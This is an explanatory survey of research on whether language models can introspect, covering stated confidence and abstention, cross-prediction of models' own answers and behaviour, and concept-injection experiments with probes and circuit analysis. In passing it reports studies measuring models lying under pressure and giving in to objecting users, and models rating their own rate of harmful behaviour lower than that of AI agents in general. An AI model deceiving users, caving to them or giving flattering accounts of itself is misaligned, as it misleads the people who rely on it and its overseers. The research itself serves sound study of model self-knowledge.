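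But the first account's prediction is wrong if the model applies its threshold to the noisy signal itself. Suppose confidence is the sum of a truth signal and independent noise, both normal with equal variance, and the model abstains whenever the sum is below average. Once the truth signal is removed, the remaining noise has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness but 0.83 for abstention, because the model tends to withhold answers whose confidence the noise lowered. The first account can therefore produce the same pattern as the second.

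The noise would have to affect both the rating and the decision, which come from separate prompts. A consistent misjudgement would do this, but random variation in each reply would not. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of geography will rate its geography answers highly and also stand by them. Its residual would predict its decisions but not its correctness, even though it based both the ratings and the decisions on an estimate of correctness.

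The residual analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something that log-probability does not explain. On the factual questions, also controlling for correctness and question difficulty hardly changed this result. But the size of the shared part varies greatly. For GPT-4o's labelled ratings on the factual questions, the residual's AUROC for abstention was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

Kumaran gives particular weight to cases where the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. If the residual contained further evidence about the answer, a lower residual should go with more errors, but in these cases it went with fewer. The calculation itself may cause this reversal. When a model gives many answers the same top rating, subtracting the fitted line gives the lowest residuals to the answers with the highest log-probability, which are more often right. In an extreme case, nearly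 all of Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100. Log-probability had an AUROC of about 0.80 for correctness there, so reversing its ranking would give about 0.20, and the residual's AUROC was 0.215.

Log-probability is also an imperfect proxy for evidence. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62 for Gemma 3 on the factual questions, so it may have missed much of the model's evidence, and some of the residual would then reflect evidence rather than commitment. The residual did not predict correctness, which counts against this explanation, but the distortion from repeated ratings could have hidden a weak relationship.

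Log-probability is an even weaker stand-in for evidence in reasoning models, whose final answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is complete. On the factual questions and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut off the reasoning 95% of the way through and measured the probabilities of the options at that point. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. After controlling for correctness and log-probability, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention, but controlling for a poor measure of evidence would leave most of that power intact anyway. The prompts for the rating and the decision also included the model's reasoning, so any doubts written there could have influenced both.

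### The activations before the decision

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer, before the model saw the abstention prompt. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64. Log-probability and both kinds of rating together predicted Gemma 4's decisions with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that these signals lacked.

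The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 has the same weakness as the decision–truth gap. Correctness, unlike the decision, depends partly on facts the model may not know, so even a probe that perfectly measured the model's best estimate of correctness would predict its decisions better than it predicted correctness.

The abstention probe reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question. Kumaran infers that most of the signal appears after the model has answered. But that token also comes before the answer options, so some of the increase could come from reading the options rather than evaluating the chosen answer.

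In the steering experiment, Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low log-probability. Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the part of the first direction that was orthogonal to the second. Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high stated confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only 15.3% of its answers before steering. Steering along the part of the log-probability direction that was orthogonal to the stated-confidence direction also changed how often it abstained.

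So activations related to stated confidence can influence the decision, and their effect does not depend on the direction they share with log-probability. Kumaran did not repeat the experiment in Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80). The direction came from comparing ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether those ratings reflect commitment or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

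### Evaluation or readiness to commit

In their study of how models compute stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues interpreted the model's state after it answers as an evaluation of the answer's quality. Kumaran's later paper calls this state readiness to commit. The two descriptions can both be true if the model evaluates its answer and then uses that evaluation to decide whether to stand by it. Kumaran's summary combines them, describing a self-evaluation that is more closely tied to later commitment than to correctness.

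The error-detection study supports this combination. In that study, Gemma had to judge whether its answer was correct, not whether to show it to a user, and activations at the same place predicted its judgment. If those activations represented only commitment, they would not obviously predict whether Gemma judged its answer correct.

The activations after the answer cannot encode a finished decision, because the decision also depends on the prompt that follows. When Kumaran removed the warning from the abstention prompt, Gemma 4's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 15.3% to 3.3%, although the activations were the same because the model had not yet read the prompt. Kumaran reports that these activations fall into two groups along the probe's direction, with 15.7% of answers in the smaller group. That share is close to the abstention rate with the warning but far above the rate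 without it, so the two groups may partly reflect the decisions that Kumaran used to train the probe. A graded evaluation combined with a threshold set by the prompt fits these results better.

Varying the stated consequences of a mistake before the model rates its answer could show whether the rating estimates correctness or expresses readiness to commit. If the prompt says that a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the model should abstain more often in either case. The rating should stay the same if it estimates correctness, but fall if it expresses readiness to commit.

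## Testing whether a model knows more about itself than an outside observer does

A model that withholds a doubtful answer may only have noticed that the question was hard, which an outsider could also notice. Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about famous people and 15 of 50 about obscure people. If it states 90% confidence for every famous person and 30% for every obscure one, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81. Both scores look good, but an observer who knew the model's accuracy on each group could give the same ratings without any access to the model.

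*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with little in between. Among the obscure subjects, ratings were slightly higher when the model knew the fact in question (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance). The paper calls this weak but genuine introspective access. However, most models may know the same facts, in which case an outsider could have predicted which ones a given model knew.

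Controls based on human difficulty ratings and question length, such as Ackerman's, can miss what makes a question hard for language models in particular. Another language model is a better control because it can pick up this difficulty but has no access to the first model's activations.

### The cross-prediction grid

In a cross-prediction grid, every model predicts its own answers and those of every other model. The table shows a small grid from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Each cell gives the accuracy of one model's predictions about another's answers, with self-predictions on the diagonal.

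| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The relevant comparison is between cells in the same column, because they have the same target. Llama predicts itself 16.7 points better than GPT-4o predicts Llama, and this can't be because Llama is an easy target. Cells in the same row can differ just because one target is more predictable than another.

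One column is not enough, because a model might predict itself best only by being the best predictor of everything. If A_ij is the accuracy of model i when it predicts model j, the average advantage in a grid of two models is

self-advantage = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ − A₁₂ − A₂₁) / 2

The result here is 14.8 points. Raising a whole row or column by the same amount leaves the result unchanged, so neither a strong predictor nor a predictable target can produce it. The comparison is fair only if the outside observer has the same evidence about the target as the target itself, except for access to its internal state.

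### Predicting the model's next answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of answers they had not given. For example, a prompt might ask for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

The team fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They then tested the predictions on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. More training data did not close the gap between how well a model predicted itself and how well other models predicted it. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

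In a further experiment, the researchers trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the training included no new questions about that behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

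Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction failed for properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write, because one run of the network can't produce a whole story. Anyone able to run Llama could get the same answer by giving it the original prompt, so the model has an advantage only over outsiders who must rely on its past behaviour.

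Models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Grammar, word choice and temperature

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model's statements may match its own behaviour better than they match the behaviour of a differently trained model, even if it never consults its own state. This can happen because what a model has learned about a subject affects both what it says and what it does. The best outside observer is therefore a nearly identical model, such as a copy of the same model trained from a different random starting point.

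The study tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it measured the difference between the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences. It also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable. It then correlated each model's answers with its own probability differences and with those of every other model.

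Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. Nearly identical models and other related models predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves, while unrelated models did slightly worse, by 0.03. Results were similar when models chose between two possible next words, even in random word sequences with no right answer.

The team also used a regression to adjust for the similarity between models. In simplified form, it is

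r(A's answers, B's probabilities) = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · same(A, B)

Similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities, and "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. The team expected introspection to make c positive, but c was not positive.

A value of zero for c would have been weak evidence against introspection. Suppose A's answers are a noisy copy of its own probabilities and have a correlation of 0.25 with them, while A's probabilities have a correlation of 0.6 with B's. A's answers should then have a correlation of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 with B's probabilities. Similarity alone accounts for the drop from 0.25 to 0.15, so c would be zero even though A had read its own state. But after the adjustment, unrelated models scored 0.05 higher than the same model did, which a noisy copy would not produce, so the result counts against introspection in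 these models.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues applied the same idea to Comșa and Shanahan's temperature test. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no model did better than chance.

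Temperature is an unpromising target for testing privileged access. It affects only how the next token is drawn from probabilities that the network has already computed, so the activations contain no direct record of it. It leaves a trace only in the chosen tokens, which outsiders can also read. A model could have an advantage if it detected that it had assigned low probabilities to some of its own tokens, but these models showed no sign of using this information.

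### Predicting correctness

Binder and colleagues point out that predicting whether one's answer will be right is a different task from predicting the answer. To study how well models predict correctness, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions they would answer correctly and which the other model would.

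When the predictors could see the target's answer, Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU (83.5% to Llama's 78.3%), so it can recognise more mistakes in either model's answers. To remove this advantage, the team hid the answers. For each target, the two models' predictions were then about equally good.

In the paper's example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did "the same" with 78.2%. "The same" probably means that Qwen predicted Llama's success rather than its own, because always predicting "right" would be about 83.5% accurate for Qwen's answers. But always predicting "right" would also be about 78.3% accurate for Llama's answers, so neither model seems to have beaten a constant guess. These figures therefore can't show whether either model had useful information, privileged or not.

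Xiao and colleagues have better evidence that an outside model can judge another model's answers well. They trained Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models, including Llama3.1-8B. It separated Llama3.1-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on that model's answers alone. It also beat the much larger Llama3-70B's own confidence on MMLU by 0.265, although only Qwen3-8B was trained for the task. For catching errors, a record of many models' mistakes may be more useful than a model's own confidence.

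### How agreement hides an advantage

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model with an outside observer can miss the model's privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. If one model could perfectly predict its own correctness and used only those predictions to judge the other, it would be right about the other model on those 80 questions and wrong on the remaining 20.

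One test used probes instead of stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B read the same questions, and probes on each model's activations predicted whether each of the three would answer correctly. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Across all questions, Gemma was the only model whose own activations predicted its success on facts better than the best outside model's activations did. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor for the other two models.

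The team then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, an outside probe could have learned to predict its own model's result and reverse it.

On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better than an outsider's for all three models on all three datasets. With the larger Qwen-3-32B added as a possible outsider, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layers. There was no such advantage in maths, and on the MATH dataset the model's own probes did slightly worse on average, by 0.004 to 0.011.

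The factual advantage first appeared 25% to 40% of the way through the network's layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact, which varies from model to model, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure.

The effect is small, about 5% in the paper's summary, and that figure is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five points of AUROC. Working back from these percentages, the models' own probes averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, little better than chance. Using only disputed questions also puts outside models at a disadvantage, because any signal an outside model has about its own success points the wrong way on every question. The gap is still evidence of information specific to one model, but it overstates how much worse an outsider would do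 in ordinary use.

That information does not seem to affect what models say. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once the researchers removed the questions that all the models agreed on, confidence hardly predicted performance.

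They also compared models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the confident one should do better. This was barely true, and the effect disappeared after they allowed for differences in overall accuracy. Maths seemed to be an exception only when they paired a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could. However, a yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure and could easily miss a signal as weak as the one in the probes.

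### Predicting behaviour

A model might still know its own habits better than it knows its chances of being right. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and giving in to a user who objects. They measured how often each of 12 models showed each behaviour under various conditions. For giving in, for example, the conditions were school or university subjects. They then correlated these rates with predictions from several sources.

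| Information given | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16, the same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28, an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28, the same question about AI agents in general |

The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, may have done better with the record because it is more capable than some of the models it analysed. But models did no better when they read their own record than when they read another model's, so the useful information seems to be in the record.

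With the exact test questions, the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of +0.35 with the target's behaviour, compared with +0.24 for the target's own predictions. This comparison favours the outsiders because averaging reduces random error. In a fairer comparison, which used each model's predictions individually, they had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models, an advantage of only 0.02.

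Sometimes a model had little to know about itself that didn't also apply to other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to one model, compared with up to 97% in some tests of models acting as agents. After they removed what other models' behaviour could explain, self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour. This remaining correlation may include a little self-knowledge, but also any general patterns that the other models' behaviour didn't reveal.

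Asking about "you" consistently shifted the predicted rates. When given only a description of the situation, models predicted a rate of harmful behaviour for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage by testing explanations instead of predictions. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

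gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers then replaced the explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. In all five families, the model's own explanations produced larger gains, 30% to 36% compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points of prediction accuracy.

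Part of this advantage could come from hidden reasoning, which a model can consult when writing its explanation. But Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning, also had a 1.7-point advantage. A more serious problem is that the substitute explanations described why another model had made the decision. The models that wrote them had seen none of the target's other decisions, and Mayne and colleagues excluded models from the same family. By the grammar study's argument, a nearly identical model might have explained the decision just as well.

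*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other, using 23,944 examples for each target model. For both targets, the outside model did as well as the target itself.

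### Why the results differ

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. Part of the reason is that the studies ask models to predict different things. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model already computes most of what it needs to predict the first few characters of its own answer, but that no single run can show how often it would give in to users across many subjects. Their fine-tuning experiments support this argument. Training models on single prompts improved their predictions about single prompts but not about their general tendencies.

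Training explains some of the remaining difference. Before fine-tuning, the models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. It is not surprising, then, that the models in the grammar study showed no advantage without such fine-tuning. A model may need to learn to report a state before it can do so accurately, but that makes it harder to tell whether the model could introspect before training.

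A model's measured advantage in predicting itself also depends on the choice of outside observer. The advantage was clearest against models from other families, as in the studies by Binder and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the observer was a nearly identical model or had a good record of many models' behaviour.

Belinda Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues but did find an advantage, on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), they also found that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that on more varied tasks both models must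 first learn how the target generally behaves before any private information can help. Training both models on much larger sets of varied edits would test the second explanation. If it is correct, the model predicting itself should eventually become more accurate than the other.

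## Testing whether a model can report on its own activations

Researchers can check a model's predictions about its answers or behaviour against a record of what it did. Its statements about what is happening inside the network are harder to check, because usually nobody knows the true answer. In concept injection, researchers avoid this problem by putting a known state into the network and asking the model whether it notices anything.

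### Injecting a concept

Lindsey introduced the method with Claude models. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves what is particular to bread:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Lindsey starts a new conversation, tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey steers the model with v at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. Control trials use the same text without steering.

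The prompt can't reveal which kind of trial it is, so a model that tells the two kinds of trial apart must be getting the information from its activations. But it could be getting it indirectly. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", and it could then notice the odd word in its own reply. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then remarked that this was odd. Lindsey therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model answers yes before it mentions the concept, names the concept correctly and writes coherently. Another model judges the replies.

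Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey tried many layers and strengths, so this is a best case. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the production models claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials, so a true false-alarm rate above about 3% is unlikely. The tested models were released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to current ones.

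When a concept's vector was injected at low strength, Claude usually denied noticing anything. At high strength, the concept dominated the reply. Given the vector for "vegetables", for example, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When the injection was at later layers, Claude sometimes mentioned the concept without recognizing that it had been injected. Claude noticed abstract nouns such as "justice" most reliably. Vectors in random directions had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 in 100.

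### Hits and false alarms

A high detection rate can't be interpreted without control trials. Suppose two models, C and D, each complete 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. C reports an injection on 60 trials of each kind. D reports one on 20 of the injection trials and on none of the control trials.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hits ("yes" with an injection) | 60% | 20% |
| False alarms ("yes" without one) | 60% | 0% |
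| Hits minus false alarms | 0 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 0 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.6 |

C's replies carry no information about whether there was an injection, even though its hit rate alone makes it look three times as introspective as D. For yes-or-no reports, the AUROC is ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, so it adds nothing to the difference between the two rates. The formula for d′ gives no finite value when a rate is exactly zero, so the value for D uses the standard correction of adding half a "yes" and half a "no" to each count.

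Asking the model to name the concept does not remove the problem, because the injected vector also makes C more likely to write the name. If half of C's 60 hits included the right word, C would "detect and name" the concept on 30% of trials, more than D could. Lindsey's summary score avoids this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the rate of correct identification, which would give C a score of −0.30.

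In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials. The instruction-tuned version answered yes on about 39% of injection trials but had no false alarms. Lindsey also found that no base model scored above zero once false alarms were subtracted.

### When the injection itself causes a "yes"

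Control trials without an injection can't detect a bias that the injection itself causes. If injected vectors made a model say yes to any question, it would have many hits and no false alarms without detecting the injection. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of the injections.

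Results from open models are less reassuring. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections pushed the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about an injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and used control questions that were more like the real one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so its "yes" answers at those layers probably reflected a bias towards saying "yes".

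At some layers and strengths, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in the other model. But at one of these settings, it also claimed on 29% of trials that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to any control question, so bias explains only part of its detection rate.

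### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Detecting an injection and naming the concept are largely separate abilities. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections at its best layer, and Llama up to 32%. Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. There were no false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

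When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They argue that correct answers come from the vector's continued effect on the reply, not from the detection.

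Three further experiments support this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers set the model's previous turn to just the concept word, as in "Bread.", correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points, but detection rose by at most 11. When they stopped injecting before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.

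For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. At those layers, whatever produced the correct names was already in place when the reply began. The experiment can't distinguish whether this was a lasting effect of the vector on the stored activations or some knowledge of the content.

### Suggesting the concept in the prompt

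If a model detects only that something is unusual, it might react the same way to an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this with what they call the gaslight condition. They left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with a long series of statements telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every reply.

The models first had only two options, injection or no injection. The paper reports that four open models frequently mistook gaslight trials for injections, though results varied by model. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 49% of gaslight trials, but on only 11% of real injection trials and no control trials. Llama 3.1 8B reported one on 33% of gaslight trials, 36% of real injection trials and 20% of control trials. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported one.

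With two options, calling the gaslight condition an injection is not a bad answer, since someone has indeed put a concept into the model's context. A fairer test adds a third option, that someone manipulated the prompt. With the main wording of this test, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance. With a more conversational wording, it answered as follows:

| Actual trial | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
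|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gaslight | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for gaslight trials, partly because it reported interventions of any kind more often for real injections. In trials where it reported some intervention, it answered "injection" 52% of the time for real injections and 38% for gaslight trials. Results also varied widely between concepts, so this is weak evidence that it could tell the two apart.

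Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-option task could come from general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models can't introspect, and two features of the experiment would make that claim hard to support. First, recognizing a gaslight trial doesn't require introspection, because the strange statements are in the prompt. A model that fails to recognize these trials may be bad at the task for some reason other than a lack of introspection. Second, the best setting for Llama 3.1 70B was an injection at layer 2. An injection so close to the input may resemble a change of wording more than one made halfway through the network would.

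In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. The models could repeat the sentence accurately and, when asked what word they were thinking of, could name the concept at rates well above chance, so the injection did not simply act like extra text. But a model could name the concept just by having an impulse to say the word, so this result doesn't show that it knew where the impulse came from.

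### Predicting labels drawn from activations

Injections put a model into a state that would rarely arise otherwise. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues proposed a test that uses a model's ordinary activations instead. They ran the model on sentences describing everyday actions, some of them unethical, and labeled each sentence "high" or "low" based on how far the model's activations lay along a chosen direction. In a new prompt, they showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the labels of others. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, they took successful predictions as evidence that the model monitors those activations.

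Singh and colleagues object that a model may be able to predict the labels from the content of the sentences. One of the directions came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so a model could predict most labels by judging whether each action was wrong. To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was arbitrary but still gave every sentence a definite label. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B then fell to about that of always choosing the more common label.

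Other directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For these, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the sentences' input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them. This classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the task can be done without access to the model's later activations.

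They found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model has to predict labels that describe how strongly the true and false answers each appear in its activations. Llama 3 70B predicted the labels for the true answer with 46% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%.

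These results show that the models did not need introspection to do as well as they did, but the models may still have had it. Even an observer who can see the activations may struggle to learn an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples. But a future version of the test would have to use labels that cannot be predicted from the input.

### The mechanism behind a "yes"

Evidence from inside the network can narrow down what a model is detecting when it reports an injection. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the 62 layers in Gemma 3 27B. They used separately trained approximations of the model's feed-forward blocks to break the later processing into features.

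Some of these features, called gates, push the model towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same gates. The model therefore answers "No" by default, and answers "Yes" when the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough.

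When the team reset the top 200 gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injection trial into a run without one, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates affected naming much less. When the team started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model named the concept correctly 58% of the time before the reset and 46% after. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are largely separate.

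The mechanism is also evidence against the explanation that the model is simply biased towards "yes". Removing the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. If detection came from a push in a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it, but for 23% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors triggered detection whether it was added or subtracted.

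Training partly explains why the model answers "No" by default. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised hits from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so the difference between them grew from 11 to 57 percentage points. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a trained reluctance to claim thoughts as well as a failure to notice them.

None of this refutes the anomaly explanation, because one would expect an anomaly detector to combine many weak signals of disturbance to switch off a default "No". Testing whether the gates also respond to a gaslight prompt would be more informative, because Singh and colleagues' argument is about whether the models react differently to the two kinds of disturbance.

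### Asking where the injection was

Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids the bias towards "yes" and requires more than a general sense that something is wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to reply with the token's label or "none". The researchers read the answer from the logits of the first token, so the model could not infer the injection from text it had already written, and no judge was needed to grade the answer.

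The labels were digits, letters and words, both in order and shuffled. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Average over six sets of labels | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The team kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so these figures apply to concepts that were easy to locate. Results also varied widely around the averages. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of clean trials but found the right position on 36% of injection trials. Its answers carried information about where the injection was, even though they hardly distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one.

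Two groups of attention heads produced most of this behaviour. Gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model names a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it names. The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%.

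Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They argue that it does when the model's report of the internal change meets Lindsey's criteria, which rule out translating the change directly into words. They take the gating as evidence against direct translation, because resetting the gate heads suppresses the report even when the router heads carry the location.

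The gating shows that the report has more than one stage. But a burglar alarm also has one circuit that rings the bell and another that shows which door is open, and nobody would say it represents its own state in the sense Singh and colleagues require. The disagreement is therefore largely about how to define introspection, and finding more circuits of this kind won't settle it.

The experiment is evidence against the crude detector that Singh and colleagues imagine, which responds only to unusually high activity. Such a detector should locate random vectors as well as concept vectors of the same size, but the models located random vectors less often than chance. Putting the concept word into the list without an injection also had little effect, but this is a milder test than the gaslight prompt because an extra word in a list is barely unusual.

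### When the information is there but the report is not

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines how demanding such location tasks are. OLMo 3 32B reads nine numbered sentences, and the researchers add a vector four times as large as a typical activation vector to every word of one sentence. They ask the model "Which sentence was altered?" and compare its answer with the prediction of a linear probe on its activations at the last token. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

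| Stage of training and layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, layer 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
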